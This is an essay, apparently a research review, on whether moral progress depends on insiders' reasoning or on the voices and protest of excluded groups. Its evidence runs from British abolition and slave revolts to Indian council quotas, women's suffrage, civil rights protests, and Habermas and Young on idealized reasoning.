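One reply to the argument from the voiceless is that the voiceless have advocates. People who campaign for animals also petition, march and boycott, so animal protection may owe a good deal to contention even though no animal took part. This reply preserves a role for disruption but not for the voices of the excluded, because the advocates had to recognise the wrong without hearing about it from those who suffered it. Children are a less clear case than animals, because every legislator was once a child, and children grow up and can describe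 what adults did to them.

Progress may also be slower and less secure when the excluded have no voice. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering living beings in his domain. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* argues that the treatment of animals has probably got worse since then. Kumar and Campbell list factory farming among the moral failures of the same few centuries in which slavery ended and women gained rights. The RSPCA's *Where politics fails* adds that some constitutional documents now mention animals' sentience or dignity, but are worded so carefully that they leave existing uses of animals alone. It attributes the failure of lobbying to animals' lack of political standing or representation.

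That is roughly what we would expect if voice mattered. But most people also eat meat and like it cheap, so animals might have fared badly even if they could talk. Infants can't speak for themselves either, yet almost nobody wants to repeal the laws against neglecting them. Adults love their children and have little to gain from harming them. The contrast suggests that how safe a voiceless group is depends heavily on how much insiders have to give up to protect it.

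The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject the premise that animals have no voice. In *Animals and the Right to Politics*, they argue that animals are political agents, and that people should do politics with them as well as on their behalf. They draw on research into animal cultures and societies, according to *Doing Politics with Animals* (2025), an interview with Donaldson. Meijer (2013) points out that animals clearly communicate with humans, and thinks it is a mistake to exclude them from politics for being unable to speak.

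If communication doesn't require speech, resistance might count as communication. A cow that breaks out of a slaughterhouse yard shows what she wants, much as people did when they fled plantations. Anderson counts escapes from slavery as contention, so she would need a reason not to count the cow's. One reason is that people who escaped from slavery could explain themselves. If a planter said they had run away out of childishness, they could publish a book proving him wrong, but the cow can't object when the farmer says she merely panicked.

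Her escape is still evidence about her interests, but she depends on humans to interpret it. *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* accepts that domesticated animals are citizens, in the sense of being members of a society, but argues against Donaldson and Kymlicka that they are not political agents. Whether or not animals are political agents, future people cannot resist anything.

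### How strong is the evidence for reasoning?

Protections for those who cannot speak for themselves show that progress can happen without the testimony of the wronged, but sympathy rather than reasoning might have produced it. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that nobody has good evidence that reasoning causes moral progress in the way most of its defenders suppose.

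Rehren and Blunden distinguish two ways in which reasoning could cause moral progress. It is a direct cause if so many people reason their way to better beliefs that society changes as a result. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do this and their conclusions then spread by other means, such as law, economic pressure, prestige or conformity. Rehren and Blunden criticize the direct version, which they find in Kumar and Campbell's work.

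Kumar and Campbell cite three papers, by their count, to show that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. All three are about order effects, which occur when people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read first. The cases are versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save five people by doing something that kills one. In Push, the agent kills the one person through direct physical contact, for example by pushing him off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley. In Switch, the agent diverts the trolley and the one person dies as a side effect.

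Most people think it's wrong to save several people from a trolley by pushing someone in front of it, but acceptable to save them by diverting it toward someone else. In an experiment published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people to rate both kinds of action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Those who read about pushing first rated diverting about half a point worse than those who read about diverting first. Kumar and Campbell think that people who had just condemned pushing saw no relevant difference between the cases, and so judged diverting more harshly.

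Rehren and Blunden have several objections to this as evidence about moral progress:

- None of the three papers measured consistency reasoning, and psychologists have proposed other explanations. For example, people may carry over the causal structure of the first scenario to the second.
- The effect was less than a tenth of the scale, whereas abolition required many people to go from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust.
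- Trolley cases have nothing to do with equality or with who counts morally, and psychologists have warned against generalising from them.

Even if consistency reasoning caused order effects, they would both help and hurt Kumar and Campbell's argument. They would show that people's conclusions depend partly on which case they happened to consider first, which is not a good reason to expect improvement.

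Research on moral reasoning in general isn't much more encouraging. A systematic review by Rehren found that most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection had no significant effect on people's moral judgments. Small effects might still accumulate if reasoning slightly weakened a person's confidence in a bad belief each time. But people would have to reason about the subject fairly often, and the effects would have to last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that establish either.

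Kumar and May describe better evidence, an experiment that measured real behavior toward an excluded group. Researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for giving to charity, then used meal vouchers to track what they bought. The vegetarian group bought more meatless meals over the following weeks, and a later study replicated the result. But the effect was small, and the students read an argument from a general principle, so the result doesn't support consistency reasoning in particular. Surveys of professional ethicists also suggest that argument has limited effect on conduct. Ethicists are no more likely than other people to vote or return library books, and the main exception Kumar and May mention is eating meat.

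Defenders of reasoning also appeal to history. Kumar and Campbell's case studies describe periods when people gained better access to facts about a group and moral attitudes toward it improved. Rehren and Blunden apply three standard tests of whether one change caused the other.

1. The two changes must go together, and in the same individuals. A society could contain more well-informed people and more tolerant people without these being the same people.
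2. The better information must come first. People who have already lost a prejudice may be more willing to meet the group and learn about it.
3. Nothing else may have caused both changes. Rising incomes, education or pressure to conform could make people better informed and more tolerant at the same time.

Even if a case passed all three tests, the information would still have to change the person's attitude through reasoning. Studies suggest that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge. The man with the gay brother may have felt warmer toward gay people because he loved his brother, without ever noticing an inconsistency.

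Kumar and May see reasoning more broadly, as partly unconscious and mostly social. They use this view to answer the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who observed that the arguments against dueling, slavery and footbinding were well known long before those practices ended. They reply that arguments can take years to work and often need a friendly setting. Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for its hatred of gay people, after long exchanges with people she had befriended on Twitter. She says she might never have changed her mind without the arguments. This is a plausible picture of how people change, but it makes the theory harder to test. If an argument can take decades to persuade people, almost any later change in opinion can seem to confirm that it worked.

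Rehren and Blunden conclude only that nobody knows whether reasoning is powerless. They also leave the indirect route open, which may be all the rival view needs. A few insiders could discover that a practice is wrong, and others could then follow for different reasons, as Britons did if Tam is right that abolitionists won them over by appealing to national honor. Singer's account, in which outstanding thinkers appear from time to time, fits this route quite well. But the new belief could also spread through protest, in which case insiders and excluded people would both have been necessary.

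### Would the inclusion view pass the same test?

Rehren and Blunden mention Anderson's theory only briefly. They expect the relevant evidence to come more from history, political science and economics than from psychology, because the theory relies on social movements. They consider it just as open a question whether the theory succeeds. Their three tests are a fair challenge to it too.

To show that protest and progress go together, Anderson would need to include places where people protested and nothing improved, such as the French village where the authorities hanged thirteen people. It is also unclear which comes first, since excluded people may protest more when opinion is already moving their way and they expect a hearing. Other changes could explain both protest and progress. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that slavery became easier to abolish once wage labor offered an alternative.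 The same economic change might have made it easier for people to organize. Kumar and May reply that people take workable alternatives into account when they reason, just as good plant-based food removes an excuse for eating meat. Anderson could likewise say that experiments in free labor taught people what was possible. The economic facts alone therefore don't show which side is right.

The inclusion view has one practical advantage because revolts and petitions happen in public, on known dates and in known places. Historians can compare what happened before and after them, and in districts with and without them. Nobody recorded how many people in 1790 noticed an inconsistency in their beliefs about slavery, so it should be easier to show that protest changed laws than that reasoning changed minds. But Anderson also claims that contention corrected the moral judgment of the powerful, and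 the evidence of what eighteenth-century planters thought is just as poor.

Buchanan and Powell's explanation could undercut both sides. They think human moral psychology adapts to its surroundings, and that people become more inclusive when they are economically secure and have less to fear from violence and disease. A parliament might then extend rights to outsiders mainly because its members feel safe enough to care about them. Security could also make insiders more willing to reason impartially and give excluded people the time and resources to organise, so reasoning and protest might both increase along with progress without either being its main cause. But security can't be enough, because rich and safe societies still run factory farms. Slaveholders who lived comfortably still had good reason to fear revolt, and on this view that fear would have made them less inclusive. Anderson thinks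 the same kind of disruption helped to correct their judgment, so the two theories make opposite predictions about its effect.

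## Did the voices of the excluded cause the change?

Anderson uses the British campaign against the slave trade from 1787 to 1807 as an example of contention correcting the moral bias of the powerful. Tam thinks it is a poor example because the campaigners were not the people who suffered. If she is right, the best-known reform in this literature happened largely without the excluded group.

### A campaign by Britons, for Britons

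The founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade were white, and so were most of the people who signed petitions and gave up West Indian sugar and rum. Equiano's World's *White and Black Abolitionists* places the participating Africans and former slaves on the movement's "fringes". Even the movement's emblem, Josiah Wedgwood's medallion of a kneeling man asking "Am I not a man and a brother?", doesn't portray anyone in particular. Brown says in his interview with Asterisk that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all the abolitionists expected the enslaved to keep working after slavery ended.

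Tam also disputes what the campaign changed. Anderson thinks it made Britons reflect on a wrong they had been blind to. Tam replies that most Britons already saw the wrong, that human bondage offended their religion and their feelings, and that the trade's defenders preferred to talk about money. Brown agrees that antislavery feeling was widespread by the 1780s, and stresses that holding a view is very different from acting on it. He compares this to eating meat, which he thinks people today know is cruel but do anyway. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the trade at all would have assumed it couldn't be changed.

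Tam explains this inaction with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of social norms. A group has a norm when its members have shown that they are ready to follow it together, and from then on they owe it to each other to comply. If the norm is to wear black to funerals, a mourner who wears red has let the others down, whether or not there is a good reason to wear black. Tam thinks such norms typically differ from moral rules in two ways. They hold only because members expect each other to comply, whereas murder would be wrong even if everybody accepted it. And members owe compliance to fellow members, so outsiders have no standing to say what the group's commitments require.

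Before the 1770s, on this account, Britons took pride in national prosperity and the security of property, and the slave trade served both. A man could think the trade cruel and still feel that a loyal Briton should support it. To change his mind, he needed what Tam calls a "We"-reason, one that a member of the group gives to other members about what the group stands for, rather than another reminder that the trade was cruel.

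Tam finds the abolitionists supplying such reasons in several ways:

- Both sides said they were defending British freedom. The trade's supporters meant the freedom to buy and sell, and abolitionists answered that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power, which a master plainly had over a slave.
- The campaigner Granville Sharp called slavery "a national sin", which made it a stain on the country as well as on the slaveholder.
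- Abolitionists described planters as "colonials", and so cast them as people who had fallen away from British standards.

Her theory explains why Quakers made no progress while they argued as Quakers, and did much better once they addressed the public as fellow Britons. It doesn't explain the timing so well, since Britons could have appealed to national honour in 1750. Brown attributes the timing to the American Revolution. Once the political elite had split over America, each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery, and a subject that nearly everyone had avoided became political.

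Appeals to honour also encouraged a flattering account of the nation. Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* describes how the abolitionists won a national following partly by forgetting how much Britain had done to develop slavery. This would have been harder if the campaign had included more of slavery's victims.

### Equiano, Cugoano and the fugitives

One of Tam's own examples depends on an enslaved man's resistance. The abolitionists' best authority for their reading of British freedom was Lord Mansfield's 1772 judgment, which the public took to mean that slavery was foreign to English law. The case arose because James Somerset had run away from his owner in England, who recaptured him and wanted to ship him to the colonies. Sharp, who helped Somerset, had become involved with slavery cases a few years earlier by helping another enslaved man in London, Jonathan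 Strong.

Somerset was not unusual. Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025) reports the conclusion of the historian Simon Newman's article *Taken Not Given* that most people of colour in Britain were already free by 1772, many because they had freed themselves. Tam accepts that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without slave resistance, and she says that "We"-reasoning and the moral claims of the enslaved worked together. Her disagreement with Anderson is therefore smaller than it first looks. She accepts that the voices of the enslaved mattered, but denies that they were enough or that they were an equal part of the campaign of 1787 to 1807.

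Former slaves also joined the campaign. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were founding members of the Sons of Africa, a group of Black men in London. The group wrote to newspapers and spoke in public against slavery, according to the London Museum's *Ottobah Cugoano*. Cugoano had been kidnapped at 13 in what is now Ghana and enslaved on a sugar plantation in Grenada. He reached England in 1772, gained his freedom and worked as a servant. In 1787, the year the Society began its work, he published *Thoughts and Sentiments*, a book against both the slave trade and slavery itself.

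Tam sets Cugoano aside because he called himself an African and held more radical views than the rest of the movement. But Cugoano addressed his book to "the inhabitants of Great-Britain", and much of it argues from commitments they already had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano*, his central argument starts from the shared belief that theft is wrong and the English law that anyone who knowingly buys stolen goods must return them. Slavery steals a person's liberty, so a planter is holding stolen goods. Cugoano added that slavery was putting the country in debt to benefit a few rich men, and that God would punish Britain for it. These are "We"-reasons except that they came from an outsider, which suggests that an outsider can supply them if he knows the insiders well enough.

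His book is also evidence against Tam's claim that the trade's defenders made no unsound moral arguments. In much of it he answers James Tobin, who had written in 1785 that slaves in the West Indies were better off than the British poor. He also opposed writers who held that nature or the Bible destined Africans for slavery. Tam is probably right that racist arguments had little authority in Parliament by the early nineteenth century. But if these arguments were worth rebutting in a book in 1787 and had lost their force by 1807, somebody had discredited them in between, and that is the moral learning she says did not take place. Equiano and Cugoano were well placed to discredit them, since their books gave any reader an answer to the claim that Africans could not reason.

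Cugoano seems to have thought that Britons half knew that slavery was wrong. He repeatedly called the wrong "evident". On the Encyclopedia's reading, he meant that his readers should have seen it through reason, Scripture and their own feelings, but that rich men's excuses had deceived them. He also told readers who disapproved of slavery that anyone who knew of it and did nothing shared the guilt.

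He asked for things that earlier white abolitionists had not proposed, including days of national mourning and a British naval campaign to stop other countries' slave trades. He also blamed Parliament, the King and the Church of England, which white abolitionists usually avoided doing. But he was not always the most radical voice. He wrote of emancipation without a moment's delay, yet his detailed plan immediately freed only people who had served seven years, behaved well and learned something of Christianity. Many scholars take this as a concession to his readers. If so, what excluded people said in public is an imperfect guide to what they wanted.

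Sources disagree about how much difference these men made. Heritage Calling's *5 Black Heroes of the Abolition Movement in Britain* (2016) gives formerly enslaved people a crucial role, while Equiano's World treats them as marginal. Both could be right if a few people provided evidence that thousands of others repeated. Abolitionists did rely on interviews with former slaves. But nobody measured opinion before and after Equiano's book, and the first history of the movement came from its chief organiser, Thomas Clarkson. He published it in 1808 and drew the movement as a river fed by earlier thinkers and activists.

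The Act of 1807 changed policy, and Tam makes a good case that the campaign also changed what Britons expected of each other. It is much less clear whether the campaign changed what they privately believed about slavery.

### Slave revolts and the vote of 1833

The Act did not free any of the slaves in the British colonies. Brown says that most abolitionists expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they asked first for a register of slaves, to catch smuggling, and then for milder treatment. The planters would not cooperate. The movement did not adopt full emancipation as its aim until 1830, and Parliament voted for it three years later. The enslaved played a much larger part in this second change, because they rebelled on a scale that cost their owners a great deal of money.

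Historians have long debated how much slave revolts contributed to abolition. UNESCO treats the uprising that began in Saint-Domingue in August 1791 as the event that led to the abolitions, and the historian Nelly Schmidt holds that a slave rebellion preceded and hastened every emancipation decree in the French, British, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, calls this an overinterpretation. He notes that slaves also rebelled in antiquity and the Middle Ages, and no abolition followed. In most Western countries, he argues, revolts preceded emancipation by decades or centuries. He also doubts that every revolt aimed to abolish slavery, and points out that the evidence for some reported conspiracies comes from confessions under torture. Drescher and Emmer's *Who Abolished Slavery?* includes his essay and replies by other historians.

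His strongest point is that a constant can't explain a change. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts about 70 planned rebellions in British colonies between 1649 and 1833, or one every two or three years, and for most of that time Parliament did nothing for the enslaved. But revolts can fail many times to bring change and still help bring it once other conditions are in place. After 1823 Britain had an organised movement that could use each revolt as an argument, and its leaders warned slaveholders that they might lose everything in the next one.

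British campaigning also helped to cause the revolts that advanced it, so it makes little sense to give either the campaigners or the rebels all the credit. Before the Demerara revolt of 1823, in what is now Guyana, a rumour spread among the enslaved that the King had freed them and the planters were hiding it.

Saint-Domingue is the clearest case of a revolt ending slavery, since the people who rose there won their freedom and kept it. The revolt's effect on Britain is less clear. In April 1792, eight months after it began, the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords delayed the measure. Defenders of the trade pointed to the burning plantations as proof of what reform would bring, and war with revolutionary France made any reform look dangerous. Haiti became independent in 1804 and Britain abolished the trade in 1807, but the order of events doesn't show that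 Haiti's independence caused abolition.

The connection is closer in Jamaica. On 27 December 1831 enslaved people across the north-west of the island rose in a revolt that became known as the Baptist War because many leading rebels were Baptist converts. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, reports that the attacks damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates and that troops and militia killed around 500 people. He thinks Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833 partly to prevent more disorder. The revolt may also have influenced the British public through the missionaries. Haigh (2020) examines how events in Jamaica affected people in Britain, starting from an old missionary claim that outrage at the colonists' persecution of the missionaries was crucial to the Act. Tam could welcome that explanation, since it implies that planters' treatment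 of the churchgoers' own ministers roused them when reports of dead slaves had not.

Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, tries to measure the effect of revolts on votes in Parliament. For example, several residents of one English town might have owned slaves in Jamaica, which had a large revolt in the years before 1833, while several residents of a similar town owned slaves in Barbados, which did not. If revolts helped abolition, the first town's MP should have been more willing to support it.

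Leon-Ablan compared 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. The abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed, so he used seven contested votes on its terms from June and July 1833. He counted a constituency as supporting abolition if one of its MPs took the abolitionist side at least once. The more slave owners a constituency had in colonies with large revolts, the more likely it was to count as a supporter. He estimates that revolts account for 37 to 43 of the votes for abolition.

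His explanation is that revolts made slaves a worse investment. After a large revolt in Jamaica, the price of slaves fell, exports dropped and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. This gave owners in Britain more reason to accept abolition in return for compensation, and Parliament eventually paid them £20 million, about 5 percent of the country's annual output. Candidates who had publicly pledged to support abolition did no better in the affected constituencies. Instead, winners who had made no pledge later came to support it, which fits private pressure from slaveholders better than a moral awakening among voters.

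The study is an unfinished working paper, and there are two other reasons to be cautious about it. First, Leon-Ablan repeated the analysis for colonies that had no large revolt. As he expected, the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the one for St Vincent is slightly larger than the one for Jamaica and is insignificant only because it is less precise. The check therefore can't rule out that owning slaves anywhere in the Caribbean had much the same effect. Second, the seven votes were about compensation and the "apprenticeship" that was to follow slavery. An owner who wanted to be bought out on good terms had no obvious reason to want his MP to side with the abolitionists on those questions.

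If the result holds, it shows that enslaved people helped to change policy, but it is no evidence that they changed anyone's moral beliefs. An owner could vote to free his slaves for cash without changing how he thought about them. Anderson would still count the Act as progress, but in her theory the powerful learn something from contention, whereas owners who see an asset's price fall learn only that the asset is risky.

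Enslaved people also made claims in law. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article on their legal politics, treats the 1833 Act as settling a long dispute over whether they were private property or royal subjects with a right to legal protection. A royal subject has a claim on the Crown, which is closer to the equal standing that Black abolitionists demanded. But History Today notes that former owners received compensation and former slaves received none. British officials also continued to show little patience with freed people's demands. According to the historian Hilary Beckles, colonial forces killed more Black people suppressing revolts in the fifty years after 1838 than in the fifty years before.

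### Village councils led by women

Nobody can test whether Britain would still have abolished slavery in 1833 without the Baptist War. Researchers can learn more when a reform reaches some places and not others, especially if chance decides which. India provided such a case in the 1990s, when a constitutional amendment reserved for women a third of village council seats and a third of the posts of council head. In the states that researchers studied, the councils that had to elect a woman as head were chosen almost at random.

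In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) surveyed 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. To find out what men and women wanted, they recorded the complaints and requests each had brought to the council. Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did, and councils whose headship was reserved for a woman spent more on it. In West Bengal, these councils had built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities on average, compared with about 15 in the other councils. In Rajasthan, where men cared more about roads than women did, councils led by women also did less for the roads.

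These councils changed their policy because a woman had the authority to act on what she heard. Councils led by men also had women members, and women could bring complaints to a male head too. Male heads may have lacked a strong enough reason to fix the wells more than they lacked information about them.

The result has not appeared everywhere. Ban and Rao (2008), in *Tokenism or Agency?*, studied village councils in four southern states and found no clear sign that women heads followed women's priorities more closely than men did. Women in reserved posts also did worse where upper castes owned most of the land, which suggests that a law can put women in office without giving them much control over the people they have to work with.

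Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, tested whether the quotas also changed attitudes toward women leaders. They played villagers in West Bengal a recording of a leader's speech, read by a man for some listeners and by a woman for others. In villages that had never had a reserved headship, men rated the leader less effective when the voice was female. In villages that had already had a woman in charge, this bias largely disappeared, and men also became less likely to associate women with the home. After two rounds of reservation, nearly twice as many women ran for and won the headship as in councils where it had never been reserved.

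This is the best experimental evidence that inclusion can correct a false belief about what an excluded group can do. It resembles Anderson's claim that fugitives and soldiers undermined the belief that Black people were helpless. But villagers who had seen a woman lead said they preferred male leaders as much as everyone else did, even though they had revised the factual belief that used to support this preference.

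In *Can Descriptive Representation Change Beliefs about a Stigmatized Group?*, Chauchard (2014) compared villages in Rajasthan where a quota had put a member of the Scheduled Castes, once called untouchables, at the head of the council with similar villages where it had not. Members of the dominant castes in the first group of villages did not think more highly of the Scheduled Castes, but they reported less intention to discriminate, apparently because they now thought that their neighbours and the law disapproved of it. Much as Tam describes in Britain, people's expectations of each other changed while their private views changed little, but here an excluded person's presence brought about the change.

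### Votes for women

American states gave women the vote at different times, mostly between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) compares each state before and after the change with states that had not yet made it. Once women could vote, legislators voted differently and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The fall was entirely in deaths from infectious diseases that cleanliness helps prevent, so general prosperity is unlikely to have been the cause.

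The benefits extended to education as well as health. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2021) found in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* that children from disadvantaged families, especially Black children and white Southerners, stayed in school longer if they grew up after women in their state had won the vote.

Both studies show large changes in policy, but neither measured moral belief. Legislators changed course almost at once, which looks more like a response to votes than a change in their moral views. In 1921 Congress funded a national programme for the health of mothers and infants, but let it lapse in 1929, by which time politicians had noticed that women did not vote as a bloc. If politicians had been persuaded that infants' lives deserved the money, how women voted should not have mattered so much.

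### A seat at the table

People can be included in a discussion and still go unheard. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) arranged 94 five-person discussion groups. Each group had to agree on a rule for sharing out money, including whether to guarantee the poorest members a minimum, and the rule then applied to members' actual earnings. The researchers varied the number of women from none to five and had some groups decide by majority and others unanimously.

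In most mixed groups, women spoke for less than their share of the time, and the others regarded them as less influential. The gap was largest when a group had few women and decided by majority, because the men could settle the matter without them. Women spoke as much as men when they were a large majority under majority rule. They also spoke about as much as men when they were few but the decision had to be unanimous, because the others needed their agreement.

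Women's silence also affected what the groups discussed and decided. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, 2014), a later study of the same groups, found that women raised the needs of children and the poor more often when the number of women and the voting rule favoured them. Men also did so more often, and the groups chose more generous minimums. These were strangers making decisions over small sums, so the results are only limited evidence about real policy, and the men may have changed what they said more than what they believed. But the experiment is of practical use to Kitcher, who wants everyone's perspective included in moral discussion, because it found that women with the same opinions were heard under one voting rule and not under another.

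### Black protest and white opinion

The American civil rights movement offers the most direct test of contention, because researchers can compare the dates and places of protests with polls and election returns. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. When protesters were peaceful, and especially when police or white mobs attacked them, newspapers and members of Congress talked more about civil rights and the public became more concerned about it. Democratic presidential candidates won 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote in counties near peaceful protests. When protesters used violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder.

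Places with riots might have been moving towards the Republicans anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to separate the riots' effect from any existing trend. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots broke out in more than a hundred cities, but fewer people went out where it rained. Comparing wet places with dry ones, he estimates that violent protest moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters to the Republicans that November, and probably decided the election for Richard Nixon. The method assumes that April's rain affected the November vote only through the riots. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2024) lists 194 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could violate that assumption.

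Wasow's results support Anderson's claim about attention but are harder to reconcile with her claim about correction. Disruption did make white Americans pay attention to Black demands, but when it turned violent, many of them focused on their own fear instead. If Leon-Ablan is right, the enslaved rebels of Jamaica helped their cause even though they burned estates, perhaps because the people they had to move were distant owners who could be bought out. White voters in 1968 were offered no such compensation and believed that the violence might reach them.

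Voting for a Democrat isn't the same as holding a moral belief, though, and studies of lasting changes in belief have had mixed results. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder, 2018) found that white people in counties that had seen civil rights protests were still more liberal on race decades later. *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites' Racial Attitudes?* (Biggs, Barrie and Andrews, 2020) reanalysed the data and concluded that the result did not hold up. Protesters may have chosen places where white residents were already more sympathetic.

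Violence does not always produce a backlash. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) compares votes on ballot measures in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters. The two findings are compatible because voters in Los Angeles were deciding whether to pay for schools, while voters in 1968 were choosing a president, and one candidate had promised them order.

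## Can insiders work out what the excluded would say?

Voters in Los Angeles backed more money for schools after a riot, and villagers in West Bengal viewed women leaders more favorably after a woman had led them. A defender of insider reasoning can accept both results and reply that ordinary people are ignorant, busy and inclined to believe what suits them. This leaves open whether an insider who knew every relevant fact, had no bias and gave each question enough time would still need to hear from anyone else.

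The answer depends on what inclusion contributes. Excluded people might supply information, correct bias, force insiders to pay attention, or give the agreement that makes a norm valid.

### What a perfect insider could do without

An insider who already knew how a practice affected the people living under it would learn nothing from their testimony. If Condorcet had known what enslaved people wanted and what they could do, he would have had no reason to delay their emancipation. So testimony seems replaceable in principle as a source of information, but in practice we usually learn how a life feels from someone who has lived it.

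If we assume an insider is unbiased, she also seems to need no correction from the excluded, but that assumption doesn't explain how to make her unbiased.

If we assume that the perfect insider is already paying attention, no one has to force her to. But this removes the need for contention only within the thought experiment. If she had written to the planters of Jamaica in 1780 with her conclusions, they could have ignored the letter.

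Predicting someone's agreement is different from having it. Suppose a woman would gladly lend her bicycle to any neighbour who asked. A neighbour who takes it without asking doesn't have her permission, even if he predicted her answer correctly. If a norm needs people's agreement in the same way, then insiders who know exactly what the excluded would say still need them to say it.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether voice is evidence of what is right, in which case better evidence can replace it, or part of what makes a norm right, in which case it is irreplaceable.

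Each answer has an awkward consequence. If every norm needed the actual agreement of everyone it affects, a slaveholder could veto abolition, and no climate policy could be valid until the people of 2200 had approved it. But if voice is only evidence, a ruler who could read minds could set the rules without consulting anyone, and nobody would have grounds to complain as long as she got them right. Many people would still object, and one way to make sense of their objection is to separate which rule is right from who may impose it. The ruler might know what justice requires and still have no authority to impose it. On this view, the idealizer is mostly right about moral knowledge, but excluded people still have a claim that accurately predicting their views doesn't satisfy.

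Anderson seems closer to the evidence view, though her position is not entirely clear. In her interview with Examining Ethics, she says that right principles are ones everybody could sign on to "in principle", which sounds like hypothetical agreement. Later she describes moral inquiry as inquiry into what people can actually accept. She also treats protest as evidence. One or two people who dislike slavery don't show that it is wrong, she says, but hundreds of thousands who organise against it are very strong evidence that people can't will it together.

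### Habermas and Rawls on reasoning alone

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes the best-known case that testing a norm requires actual discussion. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (published in German in 1983), he proposes a principle of universalization. Under this principle, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests if the norm were generally followed, and could prefer them to those of the known alternatives. A rule that everyone must work on Saturdays, for example, passes only if observant Jews could accept its effects on them.

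Habermas contrasts his approach with Rawls's. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". People behind the veil don't know their own race, sex, wealth or religion, so they can't favour themselves. They also have nothing left to disagree about, so one philosopher working alone can work out what all of them would choose. Kitcher saw the same feature in Kant's kingdom of ends.

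According to Habermas, a philosopher working alone can't be sure she has described other people's interests correctly, and the best protection is for those people to take part. He thinks they can also be wrong about their own interests. People interpret their needs with ideas they inherited, and others should be able to criticise those interpretations. A worker who keeps the Sabbath and an employer who never rests might both change their view of what a day off is for after arguing about Saturday work.

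Rawls replied in 1995 that he had not meant his thought experiment to replace public debate. Citizens can use it to set out and compare their reasons, but must judge for themselves whether they accept the result. If that was his view, he was closer to Habermas than Habermas supposed.

An idealizer has a sharper reply, which rests on the word "could" in the principle of universalization. No actual discussion includes everyone, lasts long enough or is free of pressure, so the resulting agreement proves little. The standard is what people would accept in good conditions, and somebody might know that without holding the discussion. Kitcher's ideal conversation is likewise a standard that no parliament meets.

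This seems right about validity, but it does less to answer the point about needs changing under criticism. If people revise what they want in response to one another, a simulator can't just poll them as they are now. It took a meeting of women to arrive at the phrase "sexual harassment", so a simulator would have had to model that meeting as well as Carmita Wood. A conversation may also end differently depending on who speaks first or who hits on the right phrase. If a simulator ran the meeting a thousand times and got several outcomes, the simulator would have to decide alone which one to act on.

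### Taking another person's place

In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young goes further. According to La Caze's summary in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (2020), Young holds that we can't understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place, because our life histories and social positions differ too much. In her view, we owe each other equal respect, which is the reciprocity in her title, but our positions aren't interchangeable. She was arguing against Seyla Benhabib, a Habermas-influenced philosopher who thought that moral respect involves being able to reverse perspectives with other people.

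Young gives an example from Oregon, where officials were deciding around 1990 what health care to fund for poor residents. They drew on a telephone survey in which many able-bodied people, asked to imagine being blind or using a wheelchair, said they would rather be dead. Most people who are blind or use wheelchairs think their lives are well worth living. Young argues that the respondents had projected their own fears. Someone who can walk imagines losing the use of her legs this afternoon, rather than a life twenty years later in which she uses a wheelchair and is thinking about her job and her friends.

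The best reply is that these respondents imagined badly because they knew too little, and that people can do better. Huntington (2016) argues in *Asymmetrical reciprocity and practical agency* that recognising another person takes a sense of both likeness and difference, and that imagination can be constructive without projecting stereotypes onto people.

Kidder (2021), in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, explains how someone might get better at empathy. He relies on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that the brain constructs emotions by predicting from past experience. A woman who fell out of a tree as a child may be frightened on a balcony where her friend feels nothing. To share her fear, the friend would need to know something about her past. Kidder recommends seeking out unfamiliar experiences, engaging with art, and talking to people whose experiences one can't have,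 as when a man listens to women describe sex discrimination.

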